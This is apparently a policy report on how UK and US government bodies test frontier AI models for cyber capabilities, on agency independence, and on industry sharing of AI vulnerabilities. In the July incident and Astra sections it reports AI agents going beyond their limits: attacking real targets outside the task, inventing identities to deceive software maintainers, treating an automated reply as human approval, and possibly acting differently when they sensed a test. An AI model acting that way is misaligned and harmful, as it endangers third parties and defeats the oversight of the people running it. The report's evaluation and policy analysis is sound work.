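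Anthropic could have built a similar network and tested its own model on it, but testing rivals' models on equal terms would have been harder, since a company normally gets a competitor's model only as a customer does, with filters in place. UK AISI could compare developers, and soon did so again. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The institute had earlier given Mythos Preview 73%, so a gap of three points means little. The result mattered for policy because two companies had reached about the same level, so one company's caution about release could no longer keep these cyber skills out of circulation.

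With results from many developers, the institute can also estimate how fast capabilities are growing. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that rate, and the institute did not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

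### An accident in July

Switching off the filters makes a test more informative but more dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

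The institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model would normally misbehave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A faulty prompt had also led some agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

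The institute admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Unusually, a government body held the logs, and the two developers had to work with it to find out how their models had behaved.

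### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

UK AISI drew on this kind of experience when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulation with imitation internet sites to see whether it would attack software outside the task. The model's cyber classifiers were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. As in the July accident, the agent created fake identities to deceive developers.

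Some of this may reflect unclear instructions. When the institute rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed such attacks only occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably no human had answered. The institute's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

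Even with these reservations, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's post of 1 September, which called Astra the company's most aligned model to date. Astra did much worse than its two predecessors on a test of whether a model stays within its limits. One test cannot settle which model is better aligned overall, but a government that had only OpenAI's post would have had no reason to raise the question. The institute published the figures in late September, almost four weeks after the rollout began. Customers could not have known them before then, though British officials could have, since the test took place before release.

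### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had weak defences, so it did not show whether models could break into a better-protected network. UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review the range's security. The main change was that nobody had planted a route for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026.

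The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for attacks. A model starts without login details and has to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs in the table below, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

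| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. By the same method as before, they are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% or more. The five hours mentioned in headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. So the government's best-informed testers underestimated the models despite having privileged access to them.

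The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might well have improved the results. But several features of the range made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside, so the test gives little evidence of whether they could have done so. The institute had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. No human team was there to notice the intruder. The British government says more generally in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

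OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level in September, so the model was already known to be dangerous. UK AISI's testing added information about hardened networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had earlier reported no successful attack on fully hardened targets. UK AISI gave the model different tasks, so its result does not refute Irregular's finding, but it does show that a government would have been unwise to be reassured by it.

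The NCSC could then say what the result meant for British organisations, which neither OpenAI nor a private laboratory was well placed to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This judgement requires knowledge of both the model and the defences that the NCSC commonly encounters. Haigh advised organisations to fix known flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

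Haigh also gave a rough deadline, saying he expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. UK AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are 4 to 6 months behind the frontier in cyber skill. The institute's 2025 tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. A developer's report on its own model could not have supplied this estimate.

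It is much less clear whether the test influenced the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that the model had been on general sale for two weeks when the findings appeared. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, but it did not link those safeguards to the test. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the findings a day before the public did, ahead of a speech on AI on 30 November.

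### The American framework of August 2026

CAISI's agreements with individual companies resemble contracts. In the summer of 2026, the White House added a common procedure for testing the hacking skills of advanced American models. The procedure has its legal basis in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to produce the testing framework by 1 August but only asked companies to take part. Trump had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

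Officials met the deadline and then declined to publish the result. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, found that they would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it either. Outsiders have pieced together a few of its terms:

- Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.
- The tests assess whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.
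- Only the most advanced American models are likely to be covered, according to people who spoke to Politico.
- Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even say that a review took place.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it may have changed who takes part and when more than it changed the tests. The 30-day period is long enough to run existing tests, even ones in which a single attempt lasts two days. But UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so an agency would have to start designing a test like that well before the new model arrives.

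The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire criticizing the White House accepts that officials should withhold details that could help an attacker. But it objects that they have also withheld which companies and models the framework covers, what criteria they apply and which "trusted partners" may get early access. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had connections in the administration, or whether a refusal was fair.

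The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework should be judged as a source of early warning rather than as a safety certificate. It reasons that nobody can yet certify a frontier model as safe, and that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, officials learn which capabilities are coming and can prepare defences or consider using those capabilities themselves, and they have good reason to want privacy for this work.

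The column is probably right about what the government gains, but its case for secrecy is stronger for test results than for the rules. Publishing the definition of a covered model would not show an attacker how to break into a network. Secrecy also hurts companies, because a developer that missed the briefing cannot easily decide whether to take part. Most developers of open-source models missed it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the text. By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

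OpenAI's chief executive confirmed the review of GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The review was meant to provide a check on the company, but so far the public has only the company's description of it.

### Who tests first

British testers learned in September 2026 that their access to models also depended on the US government. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company said that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

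On 24 September Politico reported a broader request by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was the policy "because they're American companies". The official added that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

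The reason has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But British systems have the same flaws, and delay leaves them exposed for longer. Delay also deprives the Americans of a second opinion. Two teams with different methods are more likely to notice a problem than one, and no American agency has published a test of Astra comparable to UK AISI's.

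The White House had only made a request, so the companies could in principle have refused. But the same government had already used its legal powers to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, describes the companies as choosing between withholding models from the institute and risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic appeared to have complied.

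How much access Britain lost is uncertain. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. The institute had also paused its most dangerous cyber tests for part of that period because of its own accident.

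The US soon changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute without coming into conflict with the administration. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain had kept its access after working closely with the US government. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list. The institute also tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is further evidence that the reversal had a practical effect.

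When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The agency's budget and skill could not replace American consent. Some British politicians want stricter regulation of American developers, and Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would help against a reluctant company but not against an American export ban, which the company could obey only by keeping the model out of Britain.

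## Do governments have the staff and independence to judge what companies show them?

Access to a model is of little use to a government that can't test it properly or report what it finds. American car safety regulation shows what an agency needs to do both. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published by the Associated Press in November 2026, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. This work requires engineers, a test site, legal authority and the freedom to publish. An agency that checks AI companies' claims needs all of these, plus computing power.

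Its staff have to design tests and also work out what happened in them. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking would count the task as solved even if the agent made a huge mistake on the way, so somebody has to examine every step. That takes a lot of work when the tests are long. If each of GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs on the Zero Energy range took the median time, together they would contain about 470 hours of activity.

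Computing power lets an agency run open-weight models itself and repeat a test often enough to trust the result. Secure facilities help prevent theft of the models being tested. They also stop a dangerous model from reaching the outside world, which UK AISI failed to do in July. Legal standing determines whether a company has to hand anything over and whether the rest of the government has to listen to the agency. If the agency can also publish its results, outsiders can check its work, and officials will find it harder to ignore a result they dislike.

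In spring 2026, CAISI showed that such an agency can check a company's claims for itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that its open-weight model V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Digital Today reports that the model performed at the level of the older GPT-5 in CAISI's own tests, and CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the model was open-weight, but it would need an American company's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

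### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, says UK AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year. Both ratios imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

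Transformer also says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. UK AISI therefore has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on salaries, computing or outside help, such as SpecterOps' work on Zero Energy. Neither source says how much computing power either agency can use. CAISI is short of staff more than skill. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, and Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are reputed to be among the strongest in Washington.

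UK AISI has also changed leaders. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Henry de Zoete now runs it. But it kept publishing detailed evaluations throughout 2026, while CAISI has had no permanent director since July.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has regulatory powers, so their influence depends on who listens to them. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the NCSC. CAISI had much less influence in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that this work had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a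 struggle among the president's advisers and cabinet members.

The agencies' publications are most alike on Chinese open-weight models. In the summer of 2026 AISI published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI also assessed both. The agencies differ in what the public can learn about their tests of American models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders therefore have little evidence that CAISI's tests make American models safer. CAISI may still have found some vulnerabilities, because companies choose what to publish and some of its findings may be secret.

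### CAISI's year

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. He also told it to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI therefore has to both look for faults in American models and help their makers avoid foreign rules.

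In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, and the White House removed him four days later. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to an unnamed Commerce official quoted by The Information.

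In May CAISI removed the announcement of its newest testing agreements from its website. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June, says White House officials ordered the removal. It also says Cairncross and others had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. The report attributes both instructions, and the reason for the second, to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

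The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. The NSA's director decides when to share those results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). A short pause in publication makes sense while officials decide which cyber results are too dangerous to release, but that is a weak reason to withhold other findings, or to keep withholding them for months.

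CAISI still published some assessments. It completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, and an NDTV article from later that month, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, described it as published. The British and American agencies also issued *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, about a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both assessments cover Chinese models, so the halt may have been aimed mainly at results on American ones. Even so, the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

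Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that a Commerce spokesperson confirmed his departure, but the administration gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. Earlier in July, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

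### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published tests help private researchers improve their own tests and help American businesses learn about security flaws in Chinese models.

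On 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking for the specific justification for each leadership change, for the missing announcement and for the blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). He also objected that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to do so "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan. Khanna writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, so the letter is poor evidence that anyone forced Fall out.

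Khanna wanted an answer by 1 September, but the Commerce Department's record suggests he had little reason to expect one. On 16 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not say whether any of those requests concerned CAISI.

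The courts have not yet produced much either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents on the framework, despite a September agreement with the non-profit organisation that had sued for them. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that Lofgren is likely to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. As chair, she would have the power to issue subpoenas.

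### Closer to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions. In both accounts CAISSI officials would report more directly to the White House, though the accounts may describe different steps in that change.

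Some critics see the request as political interference and fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that CAISSI could gain prominence and perhaps money if it were closer to the president. Its exclusion from the June decisions gives their argument some weight, since its independence is of little use if nobody consults it.

The fear of suppression is reasonable, but the industry may not be the cause. Cairncross, who reportedly ordered the halt, wanted the government to give security more weight when it evaluates models, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. The more immediate danger is secrecy on national security grounds, which would also hide any favours to companies.

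Both sides could be right, because the move could give CAISSI more influence inside the government but less freedom to speak publicly. Closeness to political leaders doesn't seem to be the main problem, since in Britain Leung advises the prime minister and UK AISI still publishes results that embarrass developers. The critics would have much less to worry about if CAISSI's staff moved to the White House and resumed detailed reports on American models, but so far their new managers include the official who reportedly stopped those reports.

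### Collin Burns and hiring from companies

Few people outside the frontier companies know how those companies train and test models, so a government that wants this knowledge will often have to hire their former employees. These hires might own shares in their old employer, hope to return to it or trust its methods too much. They might also be too hard on its rivals. The usual precautions are to make officials sell their shares, keep them out of decisions about their former employer and make them wait before they go back to the industry.

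These precautions are awkward at CAISI because it deals with so few companies. A director who could not work on Anthropic would have to hand one of the most important developers to a deputy, and any comparison between developers would raise the same problem. This would have been a fair objection to Burns.

It does not seem to be why he lost the job. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post account that the White House removed him after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer and the Wall Street Journal link his removal to the administration's hostility towards the company. He held the job for only four days, so he can hardly have done much to favour anyone. Christiano, who came from OpenAI, stayed at CAISI. His post was less senior, but the contrast suggests that the administration objected to Anthropic rather than to industry experience in general.

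A conflict-of-interest rule works only if it treats every company alike. If a government turns away people who have worked at companies it dislikes, it loses their knowledge and gives former staff of the companies it favours more influence. Other researchers may also hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a government post that might last less than a week.

### Which remedies would work?

Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee debated in June, would raise its funding to $20 million. A draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI's implied budget. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Britain's experience gives some reason to think the money would help, since hard tests such as Zero Energy take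 so much work to build. But it can't show how much of Britain's better record comes from money and how much from its freedom to publish.

Higher pay should help CAISI compete with companies for ordinary technical staff. It would not have solved the leadership problem, because the White House removed Burns after he had accepted the job.

A company employee on secondment (loan) to CAISI would bring current knowledge but would have a stronger conflict of interest than Burns, because they would expect to return to the company. Governments can avoid this conflict by borrowing staff from organisations that do not build frontier models, as UK AISI did when SpecterOps helped it with Zero Energy.

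According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, because Commerce's task of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories, which could supply secure facilities and weapons experts. It also has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. These resources would be useful, but having them doesn't mean the department would judge those companies more independently. Moving CAISI into classified laboratories could also make its work even less public.

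Public computing would probably do less for cyber tests than its advocates might hope. At the median costs that UK AISI reported for Zero Energy, the 23 successful runs by the two Astra models come to

12 × $168 + 11 × $429 = $6,735,

which is less than 0.1% of CAISI's $10 million. The expensive part was building the range. An agency needs far more computing power if it wants to run large open-weight models itself or retrain one to find out what a criminal could do with it. Its own machines would also let it run such tests without telling a company what it was looking for.

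The most ambitious remedy is to establish CAISI by statute, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. No law now defines CAISI's duties, so the administration can change them at will. Transformer expects that a statute would protect CAISI from political pressure and help it attract staff. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators made a related demand in August for a statutory framework for evaluating frontier models.

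Recent experience with other agencies is less encouraging. The law requires the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to publish its annual reports online, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the office restricted them to people with a Defense Department access card. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to search the reports for American weaknesses. The office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

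CISA, which takes part in the new classified testing, also has a basis in statute. A statute can keep an agency in existence without protecting the staff it needs to work. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, a loss of more than a quarter.

How Congress writes the law therefore matters. Lofgren wants language that is "more prescriptive on how money is spent", because agencies have withheld funds that Congress told them to use. Congress could also set a deadline for publishing each CAISI assessment and require a written reason for anything left out. The Pentagon might have ignored such a rule too, but the members of Congress who protested could at least have cited a legal duty, whereas Khanna could cite only an action plan that told CAISI to publish "as appropriate".

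## What information passes between companies, and from governments to companies?

When an agency publishes its tests, every developer can learn from them, but some findings are too dangerous to publish. AI companies share some of these findings with each other in confidence, and government agencies give companies information the agencies would never release to the public.

Rival AI companies have good reason to warn each other because they face many of the same attackers. A criminal who loses an account with one company can open one with a competitor, and spies who fail to steal one company's model weights can try a company with weaker security. The companies also train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model may work on another after small changes.

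Companies also have reasons not to share information. A company that issues a warning reveals to competitors that its safeguards have failed, and companies can benefit from their rivals' research without sharing their own. Each company would therefore like some assurance that the others will contribute too and won't use what they learn to improve their own products.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

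The industry's main attempt to provide this assurance is a voluntary agreement from March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that all the Forum's members signed it. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data
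- threats to models, such as a group that is trying to steal or tamper with one, and the methods it uses
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at developing biological weapons, attacking computers or acting without human direction.

Prices, product plans and ordinary performance fall outside these categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses for what a company receives, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to generate training examples that close the same gap in its own model. Good tests of hacking skill are harder to classify, because a company can use them both to measure how dangerous its model is and to learn what to train it on to make it a better hacker. The agreement allows companies to use shared information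 in such tests only to find and reduce risks, but the brief doesn't describe how the Forum would notice if a company broke this rule.

Governments receive nothing under the agreement because only member companies can take part for now. The Forum's founding mandate of July 2023 included sharing with governments, but in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to do this. Its executive director told a House subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But an agency that hears from only one company may not learn that others have the same weakness.

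All the evidence that companies use the agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that either a scientist or a criminal might make. In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gave no examples and did not say how many warnings had been shared.

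The Forum could publish how many weaknesses its members shared, how long they took to pass them on and how many recipients fixed them. Attackers would learn very little from such totals. Without these figures, outsiders can't know whether all six companies contribute or one or two do most of the sharing.

Many companies that build or use AI agents do not belong to the Forum. In August 2026, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed a wider scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says that participants would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify any organisation affected. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes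 a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also points out that the usual system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit agents, since there may be no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves.

### Antitrust, confidentiality and an expiring law

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing any information with rivals. A regulator might suspect that a conversation about dangerous capabilities was cover for coordinating release dates, and an agreement to refuse the same suspicious customer can look like a boycott. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law and protect intellectual property. Even so, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, particularly about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. A company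 that does this could spread its requests over several providers, which might have to compare customer records to notice the pattern.

A company that shares information with a government also risks having a competitor or journalist obtain it through a public-records request, or having a regulator use it against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, it offers protection from liability, public-records requests and antitrust law, and limits how regulators may use the information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains that the Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

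The Act's protections cover cyber threat indicators, such as the address of an attacking computer, and defensive measures. A jailbreak that helps hackers might qualify, but a finding that a model is good at designing pathogens almost certainly would not. Much of what the Forum's members share therefore falls outside the Act's protections.

Companies also cannot be sure that the Act will stay in force. Congress originally enacted it for ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that on 3 February President Trump signed a renewal that applied retroactively from the original expiry date. This helped companies that had shared information during the gaps,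 but they could not have counted on it at the time. Many lawyers expected the lapses to discourage sharing, which is plausible but hard to measure because there is no record of warnings that companies did not send.

Another short extension keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026. A longer one has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The House put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill, along with a legal definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). On 3 December, eight days before the Act was due to expire, Senate leaders were still negotiating over the package that might include the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For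 Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

Another lapse of the 2015 Act could damage Gold Eagle, the White House programme for reports of software flaws. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a voluntary programme for AI developers and operators of essential services, managed by the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War. The programme checks reports of flaws that AI models have found, removes duplicates and passes the confirmed flaws to software makers and operators.

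### How a sector shares warnings

Companies in many American industries already exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which usually serves one sector. Suppose a bank receives an email containing new malicious software. It sends the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file to its sector's center. Analysts there check the details, remove anything that identifies the bank and look for similar reports from other members or the government. They then alert the rest of the sector and state how widely recipients may share the warning. Other banks can block the file before anyone opens it, and one of them may recognise the attack and add what it knows.

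CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a bipartisan group of senators suggested an ISAC for AI, which would connect AI companies with national security agencies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act to make such an ISAC possible. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, an office that would combine information from several organisations.

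Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than found a new institution, because building on existing trust is faster. He is probably right about speed, though he runs one of those channels. The existing channels also leave gaps between sectors. The banks' center knows who is attacking banks and the Forum's members know how their models fail, but the Forum's agreement doesn't let it share its members' information with the banks.

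An ISAC for AI would also have a harder job than the banks' center. A bank can block a malicious file within minutes of an alert, while a developer that learns of a jailbreak may have to retrain a filter and then check that the new version doesn't refuse legitimate requests.

### What governments give companies

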